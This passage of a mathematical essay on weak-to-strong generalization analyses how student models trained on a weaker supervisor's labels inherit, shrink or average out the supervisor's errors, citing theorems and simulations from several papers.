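A student with a slightly worse feature can get an error below 0.16. Suppose its only feature is $y + 0.176\zeta$, which has a correlation of about 0.985 with the target. Trained on true labels, this student would have an error of 0.03, while the student with only $y$ would have none. Trained on the weak labels, it learns about $0.666y + 0.117\zeta$, and its error is $0.334^2 + 0.117^2 \approx 0.126$. The weak labels also contain some $\zeta$, so the $\zeta$ in the feature strengthens its relation to the labels and raises its weight. This undoes some of the shrinkage but adds a small handwriting error.

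Medvedev and colleagues prove a limit that covers this case. It holds for any features, even if the student and supervisor are not projections, provided that both models are shrinkage-optimal (shrinking their predictions would not improve their fit).

The argument is geometric. Scale the target so that $\|f\| = 1$ and let $L$ be the supervisor's error. A shrinkage-optimal student satisfies $\langle s, s - g\rangle \le 0$, and so

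$$\|s - \tfrac12 g\|^2 = \langle s, s-g\rangle + \tfrac14\|g\|^2 \le \tfrac14\|g\|^2 .$$

The student therefore lies in the ball that has the line from 0 to $g$ as its diameter. Its distance from the target is at least the distance from $f$ to the nearest point of this ball, $\|f - \tfrac12 g\| - \tfrac12\|g\|$. If the supervisor is a best fit, then $\|g\|^2 = \langle g, f\rangle = 1 - L$, which gives $\|f - \tfrac12 g\|^2 = (1+3L)/4$. Hence

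$$\|s - f\|^2 \;\ge\; \tfrac14\left(\sqrt{1+3L} - \sqrt{1-L}\right)^2 .$$

At the same $L$, a supervisor that stopped early is shorter than a best fit, and the distance only grows. At $L = 0.4$ the right-hand side is 0.126, so the student with the contaminated feature has essentially the lowest possible error. The expression is close to $L^2$ for small $L$ and never below $\tfrac34 L^2$, a value it reaches at $L = 2/3$. Giving up the assumption that the student can express the target thus lowers the limit by a quarter at most. (For random-feature networks, Oliveira and Paquette find a limit of the full $L^2$.)

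Neither limit applies if something other than the weak labels moves the student's predictions away from zero, such as starting training from nonzero weights.

### Why the student cannot simply undo the shrinkage

In the example, the student with only $y$ learns $0.6y$, so dividing its predictions by 0.6 would remove the remaining error.

Dividing the weak labels by 0.6 before training has the same effect. The labels become $y + 0.816\zeta$, whose error is independent of $y$ and has variance 0.667. Their mean squared error rises from 0.4 to 0.667, but the error is now pure noise for the student, whose expected error is $0.667/(N-2)$. That is 0.067 for 12 labels and 0.0067 for 102, compared with 0.184 and 0.162 for the original labels. The division lowers the student's expected error when there are at least five labels.

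Noise in the supervisor's own training could produce the same labels by chance if it made the weight on $h$ 1.29 instead of 0.775. The limit therefore does not hold for every supervisor trained on finite data.

The student's weight of 0.6 is an example of the bias toward zero that Hyslop and Imbens describe for survey reports. According to *Outcome-Calibrated Regression and Predicted Outcome-Based Inference* (2026), regressing least-squares predictions on a variable related to them only through the true outcome gives the true slope multiplied by a fixed factor. In the essay example this factor is 0.6, the share of the target's variance that the supervisor explains. *Shrink Responsibly* (2026) finds the same for estimates that economists shrink toward a common average. It advises against shrinking in this case because the noisier raw estimates leave the slopes unbiased.

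Rescaling does not help every student. The student with both $y$ and $\zeta$ reproduces the supervisor, which is already the best multiple of $h$, so any other scale increases its error. For the student with $y$ and $w$ at $r = 0.5$, the best factor, 1.43, reduces the error from 0.22 to 0.14.

The larger obstacle is that the right factor can't be determined from the weak labels. Suppose the target were $0.6y$ and the supervisor gave each essay its correct value plus $0.49\zeta$. Every weak label would be the same as before, and the student would again learn $0.6y$. That would now match the target perfectly, and dividing by 0.6 would create an error of 0.16. No number of weak labels is enough to distinguish the two cases. Li and Cai prove this for several supervisors at once, each of which predicts some multiple of the target plus a remainder. Multiplying the target by any nonzero number and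 dividing all the supervisors' multiples by the same number leaves the weak labels and the students unchanged.

Fitting the weak labels more closely would not help either. Raising the student's weight from 0.6 to 1 increases its misfit to those labels from 0.24 to 0.40, so further training on them would bring the weight back down.

Knowing how the supervisor was trained narrows the possibilities. A best-fit supervisor satisfies $\langle g, f\rangle = \|g\|^2$, and both the right-hand side and the average product of $g$ with any of the student's features can be measured without true labels. If the target is $ty$ for some unknown $t$, the equation becomes $0.6t = 0.6$, so $t = 1$, which rules out the alternative target $0.6y$. But this one equation determines the target only because there is one unknown. For the student with $y$ and $w$ at $r = 0.5$, both $y$ and $0.6y + 0.98w$ satisfy the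 equation.

Li and Cai show that such ambiguity can change which supervisor is the better choice. In one of their examples, two supervisors are exact least-squares fits, each with an error of 5 under either of two possible targets. A student trained on the first supervisor's labels has an error of about 4.8 under one target and 7.5 under the other, and these errors are reversed for a student of the second supervisor. Choosing between the supervisors therefore requires some true labels, even when their training rules and exact errors are known.

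If the scale is the only thing missing, a few true labels are enough. Choosing a scale is a special case of Li and Cai's problem of weighting supervisors, with a second supervisor that predicts zero for every input. For Gaussian features and a student that can express the target, their formula gives an expected error of

$$R + \frac{\sigma^2 + R}{m-2}$$

after fitting the scale to $m$ true labels with noise variance $\sigma^2$, where $R$ is the error at the best scale. Suppose a student with 100 features has learned an exact multiple of the target from unlimited weak labels, so that $R = 0$. With 202 true labels and $\sigma^2 = 1$, rescaling leaves an expected error of $1/200 = 0.005$. Fitting all 100 weights to the same 202 labels would leave $100/101 \approx 0.99$.

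## Noise in the supervisor's own training data

The lower limit on the copied error applies to a supervisor that has learned everything its features allow. A supervisor trained on only a few hundred noisy labels may make errors even if its features suit the task perfectly, because chance errors in the labels affect its weights.

Suppose the supervisor can express the target. Putting its labels $y_i = f(x_i) + z_i$ into the least-squares formula gives the error

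$$e(x) = \phi_w(x)^\top \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_w(x_i)\phi_w(x_i)^\top\Big)^{-1} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_w(x_i)\,z_i .$$

The expression to the right of $\phi_w(x)^\top$ is the vector of errors in the supervisor's weights, which stays fixed after training. If the supervisor has 200 features, this vector has 200 entries, and a million weak labels contain no more randomness than those 200 numbers.

To see which of these mistakes reach the student, choose functions $b_1, \dots, b_{d_w}$ in the supervisor's span that have average square 1 and are orthogonal to each other. The error is then $e = \sum_i a_i b_i$. If the supervisor's features are Gaussian, the numbers $a_i$ have mean zero, are uncorrelated and all have variance $\sigma^2/(n - d_w - 1)$, so the noise spreads evenly over everything the supervisor can express. A student with unlimited weak labels copies $Pe = \sum_i a_i\,Pb_i$. Its expected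 copied error is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Pe\|^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{n - d_w - 1}\,\sum_{i=1}^{d_w} \|Pb_i\|^2 .$$

Each term in the sum is between 0 and 1 and gives the share of one supervisor direction that the student can express. The sum is the overlap dimension, $d_{s\wedge w}$. For example, suppose the supervisor has the house features $u$ (size) and $v$ (station), and the student has $u$ and the bus-stop feature, whose correlation with $v$ is 0.6. The student can express all of $u$ and a share $0.6^2 = 0.36$ of $v$, so the overlap dimension is 1.36.

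Dong and colleagues call this number the correlation dimension. They define it as the sum of the squared cosines of the angles between the two feature spaces, which amounts to the same thing. (Their introduction leaves out the squares, but the formal definition and the proof include them.)

### The theorem and its proof

With finitely many weak labels, the noise that the student cannot express also matters. Theorem 1 of Dong and colleagues covers both parts. It assumes that the supervisor's features, the student's features and the features behind the target are jointly Gaussian. The two models use exactly $d_w$ and $d_s$ feature directions, neither has a penalty on its weights, and $n$ exceeds $d_w + 1$. The student's variance, meaning the part of its error that comes from the label noise in stage one, is then exactly

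$$\underbrace{\frac{\sigma^2\,d_{s\wedge w}}{n - d_w - 1}}_{\text{shared directions}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{\sigma^2\,(d_w - d_{s\wedge w})}{n - d_w - 1}\cdot\frac{d_s}{N}}_{\text{other directions}} .$$

The proof treats the $N$ weak labels as a single vector. Least squares projects this vector onto the $d_s$-dimensional space of vectors that the student's features can produce on the $N$ inputs. Averaging over the supervisor's training data gives every function $b_i$ the same weight, $\sigma^2/(n - d_w - 1)$, so the only remaining step is to find how much of each function is left after the projection.

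Each $b_i$ is the sum of $Pb_i$, which the student can express, and $Qb_i$, which it cannot. The student's fit keeps the values of $Pb_i$ in full. The values of $Qb_i$ are uncorrelated with the student's features and, since everything is Gaussian, independent of them. The fit therefore projects $N$ random numbers onto $d_s$ dimensions, which keeps a share $d_s/N$ of their squared length. Weighting these squared lengths, summing over all $b_i$ and dividing by $N$ gives the two terms.

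Dong and colleagues' simulations use $d_s = 100$, $d_w = 200$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.01$. Suppose the supervisor has $n = 401$ labels, so $n - d_w - 1 = 200$. Each of its 200 directions then has noise with mean square $0.01/200 = 0.00005$, and its total error is 0.01. The table compares students of such supervisors with a student whose labels have independent noise of variance 0.01.

| Source of the label errors | $N = 1{,}000$ | $N = 10{,}000$ | Unlimited |
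|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh noise | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| Supervisor, overlap 0 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| Supervisor, overlap 10 | 0.00145 | 0.0006 | 0.0005 |
| Supervisor, overlap 90 | 0.00505 | 0.00456 | 0.0045 |
| Supervisor, overlap 100 | 0.0055 | 0.00505 | 0.005 |

Without overlap, the supervisor's error harms the student as much as independent label noise would, as in the example of the car's logo and its body design. With any overlap, some of the student's error remains no matter how many weak labels it trains on. At an overlap of 100, the student's whole span lies inside the supervisor's, but its error is only about half the supervisor's because it can express only 100 of the 200 noisy directions.

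If the strong model trained directly on the supervisor's 401 true labels, its expected error would be $0.01 \times 100/300 \approx 0.0033$. Training on weak labels gives lower error at overlap 10 but not at overlap 90, where even the floor is above 0.0033.

### New inputs and other feature distributions

The theorem gives the student's error on its training inputs. On new inputs, the factor $d_s/N$ becomes $d_s/(N - d_s - 1)$, by the earlier result for Gaussian features, while the floor stays the same. With 1,000 weak labels, the error at overlap 10 rises only from 0.00145 to about 0.00156. With 110 labels, it rises from 0.009, slightly below the supervisor's error, to 0.106, about ten times the supervisor's error.

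Dong and colleagues conclude that the student generally has lower variance than its supervisor once $N$ is larger than $d_s$. On new inputs, the earlier threshold of $2d_s + 1$ labels (201 here) applies.

They also extend the result, up to constant factors, to features that are not Gaussian. That proof treats whatever is uncorrelated with the student's features as independent of them, which need not be true, as the leftover $x^2 - 1$ showed. For features without heavy tails, any such dependence should change the term with $d_s/N$ by at most a constant factor and should not change the floor. Their upper bound for models with a penalty on large weights also has a floor.

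### Adding misspecification error back in

Dong and colleagues prove only an upper bound on the rest of the error. The student's bias is at most the supervisor's bias plus $\rho_s = \|Qf\|^2$, the student's own misspecification error. They assume that $\rho_s$, like the supervisor's $\rho_w$, is much smaller than $\sigma^2$, so the variance determines the outcome.

When all features are Gaussian, one can drop this assumption and combine the results of the previous sections. Write $\tau = (\sigma^2 + \rho_w)/(n - d_w - 1)$ for the noise in each supervisor direction, including the noise that comes from the supervisor's own misspecification. The student's expected error on new inputs is

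$$\|Qf\|^2 + \|P(f - g^*)\|^2 + \tau\,d_{s\wedge w} + \Big(\|Qg^*\|^2 + \tau\,(d_w - d_{s\wedge w})\Big)\frac{d_s}{N - d_s - 1} .$$

The second term, from Lemma 2 of Wu and colleagues, is the error caused by what the supervisor misses. It does not depend on $n$ or $N$, so however small it is, it exceeds the total error from noise when there is enough data.

Dong and colleagues also note that the student's bias is strictly lower than the supervisor's if the student can express the target and $d_s < d_w$. That advantage may be slight. If the student can express everything the supervisor misses, it copies all of that error, and its bias is lower only because it picks up less of the noise that misspecification caused in the supervisor's training. This advantage disappears as $n$ grows.

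### Averaging several supervisors

More labels for the supervisor lower the floor, and so do more supervisors. Suppose $K$ supervisors with the same features each train on a separate sample of $n$ labels, and the student learns from the average of their predictions. Their weight mistakes are independent with mean zero, so averaging divides the variance of each $a_i$ by $K$. The floor becomes

$$\frac{1}{K}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2\,d_{s\wedge w}}{n - d_w - 1} .$$

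With ten supervisors, the floor at overlap 90 drops from 0.0045 to 0.00045. The floor is the same if each input instead gets its label from one of the ten at random, but disagreements between supervisors then add noise that the student must average out.

A single supervisor trained on all 4,010 labels would do better still, with a floor of $0.01 \times 90/3{,}809 \approx 0.00024$. Averaging therefore helps mainly when nobody can pool the labels, for instance because different organizations hold them. Splitting a small set of labels does harm. If two supervisors split the 401 labels, each would have about as many labels as weights, and its expected error would be infinite. Supervisors with the same features and training labels make identical mistakes, so averaging them changes nothing.

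Averaging supervisors does not reduce misspecification error either. If ten size-only supervisors are each trained on one noisy label for each kind of house, their average prediction has an expected error of $1 + 0.25/10 = 1.025$. The 1 comes from the station effect, which all ten omit.

Supervisors with different features miss different parts of the target, but averaging their predictions can be less accurate than using one supervisor alone. With unlimited clean labels, a size-only supervisor learns $2u$ and a station-only supervisor learns $v$. Their average, $u + 0.5v$, has an error of 1.25, which is higher than the size-only supervisor's, while their sum, $2u + v$, would match the target exactly.

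| Part of the student's error | More weak labels | More labels for the supervisor | Averaging $K$ supervisors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's noise in shared directions | Stays | Vanishes | Divided by $K$ |
| Supervisor's noise in other directions | Vanishes | Vanishes | Divided by $K$ |
| What the supervisor misses and the student can express | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| What the student itself cannot express | Stays | Stays | Stays |

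### Simulations

Dong and colleagues checked their formulas on inputs with 20,000 independent Gaussian coordinates. The target depends on the first 300 coordinates, which gradually decline in importance. The student uses coordinates 1 to 100, and the supervisor uses 200 consecutive ones. When the two overlap in 10 coordinates, for example, the supervisor uses coordinates 91 to 290. The measured errors, averaged over 40 runs, agreed with the theory.

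With $\sigma^2 = 0.01$ and overlap 10, the student beat both its supervisor and the strong model trained directly on the $n$ true labels, provided $n$ was moderate and $N$ large. As $n$ kept growing, the directly trained model overtook the student. The formula above explains this: the supervisor lacks coordinates 1 to 90, and the student copies the resulting error. Over random targets, those coordinates account for about 0.00025 of the target's mean square. The directly trained model doesn't have this error, and it overtakes even a student with unlimited weak labels at about $n = 3{,}600$.

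At overlap 90, the student still beat its supervisor but not the directly trained model, in line with the calculation for 401 labels.

In a third simulation, $\sigma^2$ was only 0.0004, about the same as the two misspecification errors combined, and the student could fail to beat its supervisor. This happens when the student gains less from removing the supervisor's noise than it loses from being unable to express parts of the target. At overlap 10, the student lacks coordinates 101 to 290, which the supervisor has. These coordinates carry about 0.00005 of the target's mean square. Even with unlimited weak labels, the student falls behind once $n$ exceeds roughly 2,500, because there is then little supervisor noise to remove.

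### Estimating ages from photographs

The main test on real data used UTKFace, which has 23,708 photographs of faces aged 0 to 116. Dong and colleagues trained linear layers on frozen image models, with CLIP ViT-B/32 as the student and five ResNet models of different sizes as supervisors. They defined a model's number of feature directions as the number needed to capture 99% of the variance, which was 443 for the student.

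Students tended to recover more of the performance gap when the supervisor had more feature directions than the student (the three largest supervisors) than when it had fewer (the two smallest). The recovered share fell as the supervisor's training set grew. It rose when the experimenters added noise to the supervisor's training labels, as one would expect if students gain by averaging out noise.

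The experiment provides much weaker evidence for the role of overlap. The models' feature lists have different lengths, so Dong and colleagues used a random matrix to make the lengths equal before measuring the angles. But a random matrix has no information about which supervisor features correspond to which student features. In a space of $D$ dimensions, two unrelated subspaces with $d_s$ and $d_w$ dimensions have an overlap of about $d_s d_w/D$. The reported values are almost exactly this number when $D$ is the length of the shorter feature list.

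| Supervisor | Length of feature list | Directions $d_w$ | Reported overlap | $443\,d_w/D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 512 | 194 | 167.64 | 167.86 |
| ResNet34 | 512 | 150 | 129.97 | 129.79 |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 522 | 301.06 | 301.10 |
| ResNet101 | 2,048 | 615 | 354.52 | 354.75 |
| ResNet152 | 2,048 | 589 | 339.90 | 339.75 |

CLIP's list has 768 features. The overlap as a share of $d_w$ is therefore 0.58 for the three large supervisors and 0.87 for the two small ones, whatever their features represent. On a second image task, with colored handwritten digits, the reported overlaps are also within 8% of the random value, with $D$ now equal to the length of the longer list.

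A third experiment fine-tuned whole language models on the sentiment of film reviews and compared how their outputs depend on each weight. The resulting overlaps are open to the same doubt, because the weights of two different networks do not correspond to each other either.

One can measure the overlap without matching by fitting each function $b_i$ with the student's features on a shared set of inputs and adding up the shares of variance that the fits explain. Until someone does this for real models, the simulations are the only direct test of how much overlap matters.

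### A student that stops before it copies everything

In Dong and colleagues' theorem, the student avoids noise only where its features differ from the supervisor's. With identical features, it would copy every mistake. In *What Makes a Strong Model?*, Wu and colleagues describe how limiting the student's training also avoids the noise, even when the features are identical.

Both of their models start with zero weights and make a single pass over their data. A weight moves quickly if its feature direction varies a lot between inputs and slowly if it varies little. When the weak labels run out, the student has learned the directions with high variance and has barely started on the rest. Their Theorem 1 bounds the student's error by several terms, one of which they call the propagated teacher error. With mean squares in place of their halved errors, this term is

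$$E_{\text{learned}} + 4\delta^2 E_{\text{rest}} .$$

Here $E_{\text{learned}}$ is the part of the supervisor's estimation error in the directions the student has learned, and $E_{\text{rest}}$ is the part in the other directions. A direction counts as learned if its variance exceeds a threshold proportional to $\delta$, a number between 0 and $1/2$. In directions below the threshold, the student's weight moves on average at most about $\delta/2$ of the way to the supervisor's. For $\delta = 0.1$, the student copies all the noise in the learned directions and at most 4% of the noise in the others.

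Lowering $\delta$ shrinks the 4% but moves more directions into the learned group, where the student copies everything.

Another term in the bound comes from the student's own training and shrinks with more weak labels. The part that the supervisor misses adds a term that does not shrink. This term is an unspecified constant times the norm of the missed part, rather than its mean square, so the bound is loose when the missed part is small. For example, a missed part with mean square 0.0001 in the learned directions raises the bound by 0.01 times the constant.

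Theorem 4 removes this last term by assuming that both models can express everything. It also assumes that the target lies in a limited number of the models' strongest directions. The supervisor's noise reaches weak directions too, so a student that learns the strong ones learns the target but only part of the noise. The theorem guarantees that, with enough weak labels, the student's expected error is lower than the supervisor's.

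More weak labels also mean more training steps, which make the student copy the supervisor more closely. Wu and colleagues find that the best number of weak labels is finite, and in their simulations the error was lowest partway through training. They also bound the share of the performance gap that the student fails to recover at the best stopping point. If the two models have the same features and the variance of the $i$-th strongest direction falls as $i^{-\alpha}$, this share shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-2/(2\alpha+1)}$, apart from logarithmic factors. Here $n$ is the number of labels used to train the supervisor. For $\alpha = 1.5$ the rate is $n^{-1/2}$, so training the supervisor on 100 times as many labels would cut the bound to a tenth.

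The best stopping point depends on how many directions the target occupies, which is hard to know without true labels.

### When the two models see different mixes of inputs

So far, the supervisor's and student's inputs have come from the same distribution. In practice, the few labeled examples often come from a different source than the many unlabeled ones. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, analyze how this difference affects the supervisor's noise.

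Consider a task such as telling cows from camels in photographs. Cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand, so photographs with the usual background form a majority group and the others a minority. Let $\pi_\ell$ be the minority's share of the supervisor's labeled photographs, $\pi_u$ its share of the student's unlabeled photographs, and $\pi_t$ its share of the test photographs. Both models can express the target, which depends only on the animal, so all of the supervisor's error is estimation error.

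A case with two variables shows how the mix matters. Let $z$ describe the animal, with variance 1, and let $h$ describe the background, with mean 0 in the majority and $\mu$ in the minority. The supervisor has the features $z$ and $zh$, and the student has only $z$. Noise in the supervisor's labels gives it an error of the form

$$a_0\,z + a_1\,z\,(h - \pi_\ell\,\mu) ,$$

where $a_0$ and $a_1$ are uncorrelated and $\pi_\ell\,\mu$ is the average background in the supervisor's training data. If the student's photographs have the same mix, $z(h - \pi_\ell\,\mu)$ is orthogonal to $z$, so the student averages it out and copies only $a_0 z$. If the mix is different, $h - \pi_\ell\,\mu$ no longer averages to zero, and the student also copies $a_1(\pi_u - \pi_\ell)\,\mu\,z$. This is the earlier effect in which a shift of inputs turns leftover into copied error, now acting on noise.

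When labels far outnumber features and the spread of the background variable is 1 in every mix, the errors in this small case are

$$\text{supervisor: } \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\Big(2 + (\pi_t - \pi_\ell)^2\mu^2\Big), \qquad \text{student: } \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\Big(1 + (\pi_u - \pi_\ell)^2\mu^2\Big) .$$

The student's formula applies to unlimited weak labels. Liu and colleagues derive the general version for many variables, which replaces the 2 with the supervisor's number of features per animal variable and the 1 with an overlap dimension. The student always gains if $\pi_u = \pi_\ell$ and it has enough weak labels, and it gains more if the two models represent the background differently.

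The student can do worse than the supervisor if their mixes differ. In their example, $\pi_\ell = 0.4$, $\pi_u = 0.1$, $\pi_t = 0.5$ and $\mu^2 = 20$. The supervisor's bracket is then 2.2 and the student's is 2.8, so the student is worse even with unlimited weak labels. If the student had seen the supervisor's mix, its bracket would have been 1.

The result depends on the assumed spread of $h$. If each photograph belongs to one of two separate groups, mixing them adds $\pi_\ell(1 - \pi_\ell)\,\mu^2 = 4.8$ to the variance of $h$ in the supervisor's training data. This more varied background lets the supervisor estimate the weight on $zh$ more precisely. The recalculated error is about 2.1 for the supervisor and 1.3 for the student, so the student is more accurate after all. A different mix still increases the student's error, but by less than the formulas predict.

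Liu and colleagues trained linear layers on top of five frozen image models and paired them as supervisors and students on four datasets of real photographs with misleading backgrounds or similar cues. When the supervisor had learned from balanced data, students gained more as their unlabeled data became more balanced. When the supervisor's data contained few or no minority examples, the students' average gain was positive if their unlabeled data was equally unbalanced, and it shrank as that data became more balanced.

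Liu and colleagues also tested a remedy that needs no group labels. After the usual training, they retrained the student only on the examples where it was most confident, using a loss that reduces the penalty for confidently disagreeing with the weak labels. This raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons, with mean relative improvements of 4.3% to 11.7% across the four datasets. When the supervisor's data were unbalanced and the student's were balanced, the confident subset tended to contain a smaller share of minority examples, which brought the student's group proportions closer to the supervisor's.

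## Students that can fit every weak label

Large pretrained models have so many features that they can often fit any set of labels. A student can fit every weak label for two reasons. The span of its features may contain the supervisor's function, so some choice of weights reproduces the supervisor on every input. Or the student may have more features than weak labels, so some choice of weights matches every label on the training inputs, whatever function produced them. In the second case, a perfect fit does not determine the student's predictions on new inputs.

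Suppose a student with the house features $u$ (size) and $v$ (station) receives one label from the supervisor $2.3u$, for a large house near a station. Any weights $a$ on $u$ and $b$ on $v$ with $a + b = 2.3$ fit this label. The usual choice is the minimum-norm fit, which has the smallest sum of squared weights and which gradient descent reaches when it starts from zero. Here that gives $a = b = 1.15$. The student then predicts 0 for a large house far from a station, where the supervisor predicts 2.3. Its error against the target $2u + v$ is $0.85^2 + 0.15^2 \approx 0.75$, lower than the supervisor's 1.09. If the labeled house had been large but far from a station, the weights would have been 1.15 and −1.15, and the error about 5.35.

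### Fewer labels than features

When both models have the same $d$ features and the student has $N < d$ labels, the minimum-norm student is a projection of the supervisor:

$$\theta_s = \Pi\,\theta_w .$$

Here $\Pi$ projects onto the space spanned by the feature vectors of the $N$ training inputs. In the house example, it projects the weights $(2.3, 0)$ onto the direction $(1, 1)$.

If every direction has variance 1 and the inputs favor none of them, $\Pi$ keeps a share $N/d$ of any vector on average. Expanding the square $|\Pi\theta_w - \theta_f|^2$, where $\theta_f$ holds the target's weights, then gives

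$$\mathbb{E}\,\|s - f\|^2 = \frac{N}{d}\,\|e\|^2 + \Big(1 - \frac{N}{d}\Big)\|f\|^2 .$$

This is a weighted average of the supervisor's error and the error of a model that always predicts zero. In the house example it is $(1.09 + 5)/2 \approx 3.05$, the average of 0.75 and 5.35. With equal variances, having too few labels therefore helps only if the supervisor's error is larger than the zero model's.

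The result changes if some directions vary more than others. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* studies Gaussian features in which the $i$-th direction has variance $i^{-\alpha}$. The target's weights are random, with the same average size in every direction. The supervisor also has fewer labels than features, and its labels are noisy. The student's projection keeps a larger share of the supervisor's weight in directions with higher variance, and the shares add up to $N$. For $\alpha = 2$ and 10 labels, it keeps about 98% in the first direction, 29% in the tenth and 4% in the thirtieth. The student loses part of both the target and the error, and it outperforms its supervisor if the directions it mostly drops contain more error than signal.

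The paper reports simulations of this with 400 features and 200 labels for the supervisor. The table lists the numbers of weak labels at which the student beat its supervisor on average, all of them below 400.

| Exponent $\alpha$ | Noise variance in the supervisor's labels | Predicted | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.5 | 16 or more | 18 or more |
| 1.8 | 2 | Any number | Any number |
| 2.2 | 0.5 | 34 or more | 39 or more |
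| 2.2 | 2 | Up to 3, or 29 or more | Up to 2, or 30 or more |

In the last row, the supervisor's noise is so strong in the leading directions that a student with one or two labels outperforms the supervisor. With more labels, the student does worse than the supervisor until it has enough to recover the target.

The paper's formulas give two cases as the number of features $d$ grows. For $\alpha$ up to 2, the student outperforms its supervisor whenever the number of labels $N$ is a fixed share of $d$ below 100%. For $\alpha$ between 2 and about 2.41, this share must also exceed a threshold, which is about 8.4% for $\alpha = 2.2$ and noise variance 0.5. If the noise is low and $\alpha$ is above 2, the number of labels needed grows with $d$.

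Too many labels also remove the student's advantage over its supervisor. Each additional label adds a direction to the space that $\Pi$ preserves, so the student keeps more of the supervisor's error. At 400 labels $\Pi$ preserves everything, and the student equals its supervisor. According to the paper, Busbridge and colleagues found the same pattern in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), where language models trained on too many examples from a weaker teacher lost their advantage over it.

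A second model in the paper gives the supervisor a fixed error and no label noise. The target depends on 20 high-variance coordinates out of 400. The supervisor is trained on unlimited clean labels but has only 16 features, each a random mixture of all the coordinates. The paper's formula predicts that a student with 800 such features beats the supervisor when trained on 42 to 386 weak labels. A student with 320 features, too few to copy every possible supervisor, beats it with 45 to 143 labels and again with 649 or more, and after that extra labels do no harm.

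### A fixed supervisor as a shift plus noise

Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues (2024), in *High-dimensional Analysis of Knowledge Distillation*, derive the student's error for any given supervisor when features outnumber labels. Let the features be uncorrelated, with variances $\lambda_i$, and let $g_i$ and $f_i$ be the supervisor's and the target's weights. The student keeps approximately a share

$$k_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \tau}$$

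of each supervisor weight, where $\tau$ is the number that makes the shares add up to $N$. With $\Omega = \frac1N\sum_i k_i^2$, their result is

$$\|s - f\|^2 \approx \underbrace{\sum_i \lambda_i\,(k_i g_i - f_i)^2}_{\text{shifted bias}} + \underbrace{\frac{\Omega}{1-\Omega}\Big(\sigma_t^2 + \sum_i \lambda_i (1-k_i)^2 g_i^2\Big)}_{\text{effective noise}} .$$

The first term compares the target with a shrunken copy of the supervisor. The second has the form of an error from label noise. Here $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of any random noise added to the weak labels, and it is zero for a trained supervisor. The sum next to it remains even without that noise, because the part of the supervisor's function that the student drops disturbs the student's other weights, just as a leftover does. If the student kept $d$ directions fully and dropped the others, $\Omega/(1-\Omega)$ would be $d/(N-d)$,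 almost the same factor as for a student with $d$ features and more labels than features.

The formula is exact for the student with one house label, where it splits the average error of 3.05 into 1.72 from the shift and 1.32 from the effective noise. More generally, Ildiz and colleagues prove that it is a close approximation for Gaussian features when $N$ and the number of features are both large. Their proof requires some random noise on the weak labels.

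In this setting, a supervisor error can improve the student. The best supervisor has larger weights than the target in directions where $k_i > \Omega$, to compensate for the student's shrinkage, and smaller weights in the others. Suppose the variances fall as $i^{-2}$ and the student has 200 labels. If there are also very many features, the best supervisor amplifies roughly the first 127 directions. If the supervisor can only keep or omit each feature of the target, it should omit those after about the 198th, so a supervisor with fewer features can be more useful than perfect labels. But Ildiz and colleagues show that even the best supervisor does not change how fast the error falls as labels are added, up to a constant factor. When labels outnumber features, the best supervisor is the target itself.

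They also analyze a supervisor that learned from its own limited sample. The target's weight in each direction then shrinks twice, so if each stage keeps 90% of a weight, the student ends up with 81% on average. This analysis averages the supervisor's estimation error over its possible training samples. For a student of one particular supervisor, that error is fixed, so the formula above applies with that supervisor's weights $g_i$.

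### Fitting the errors without repeating them

In benign overfitting, a model fits the errors in its training labels but still predicts well on new inputs. For instance, in the essay example, the supervisor predicts $0.6y + 0.49\zeta$, where $y$ is the essay's quality and $\zeta$ its neatness, and has an error of 0.4. Suppose the student's features are $y$ and 10 million coordinates of pure noise whose variances sum to 10, and it trains on 1,000 weak labels.

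The noise coordinates of any two essays are almost orthogonal, and those of each essay have a squared length of about 10. The minimum-norm fit can therefore match any labels at all by assigning part of each label to that essay's own noise. For the weight on $y$, the effect is the same as a penalty of 10 times the squared weight, and the student learns

$$0.6 \times \frac{1{,}000}{1{,}000 + 10} \approx 0.594 .$$

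The student uses the noise coordinates to fit the rest of each label, mainly the handwriting term, so it matches its supervisor's labels exactly on the training essays. A new essay has new noise coordinates, which add a term to the prediction with a mean square of only $1{,}000 \times 0.24/10^7 = 0.000024$. The student's error on new essays is about 0.165, close to the 0.16 of a student with only $y$ and unlimited labels.

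This requires the total noise variance to be small compared with the number of labels. If the total noise variance were 1,000 instead of 10, the weight on $y$ would be 0.3 and the error would be 0.49, worse than the supervisor's.

Xue and colleagues prove a general version. They divide each model's features into a principal part, which the training sample represents reliably, and a remainder. The remainder may be negligible, or it may act like the noise coordinates, making each input similar to itself but to no other input. Let $K$ be the matrix of inner products between the principal features of the $N$ training inputs, divided by $N$. Each model then has a matrix

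$$P = K\big(K + (\beta + \gamma) I\big)^{-1} ,$$

where $\beta$ is the explicit penalty on its weights and $\gamma$ the extra penalty from the remainder. In the essay example $\gamma = 10/1{,}000 = 0.01$. Their Theorem 3.8 states that the prediction gap between the students trained on weak and on true labels is

$$\frac1N\,\big|P_s\,(I - P_w)\,\mathbf{y}\big|^2$$

up to a vanishing term, where $\mathbf{y}$ lists the true labels of the student's training inputs. The factor $I - P_w$ leaves what the supervisor fails to learn, and $P_s$ selects the part of it that the student's principal features can express. It is the projection rule again, now with a penalty and for students that may fit every label.

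Their Theorem 4.1 gives conditions for benign overfitting. The student's remainder must be large and regular enough to fit any labels, a student trained on true labels must be almost perfect, and the prediction gap must be smaller than the supervisor's error by a fixed amount $\Delta$. In the limit, the student's error on the weak training labels then goes to zero, and its error on new inputs is at least $\Delta$ lower than the supervisor's. In the essay example, $\Delta$ is $0.4 - 0.16 = 0.24$.

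Whether overfitting is benign depends on the size of the features that can express the error. For example, if we add the feature $c\,\zeta$ to the student, where $c$ is a fixed number, the student's span contains the supervisor's function for any nonzero $c$. With $N$ labels, the student copies a share $Nc^2/(Nc^2 + 10)$ of the handwriting term. The table shows the student's approximate error on new essays, assuming enough noise coordinates for it to match every weak label exactly.

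| Handwriting feature | 1,000 labels | 100,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
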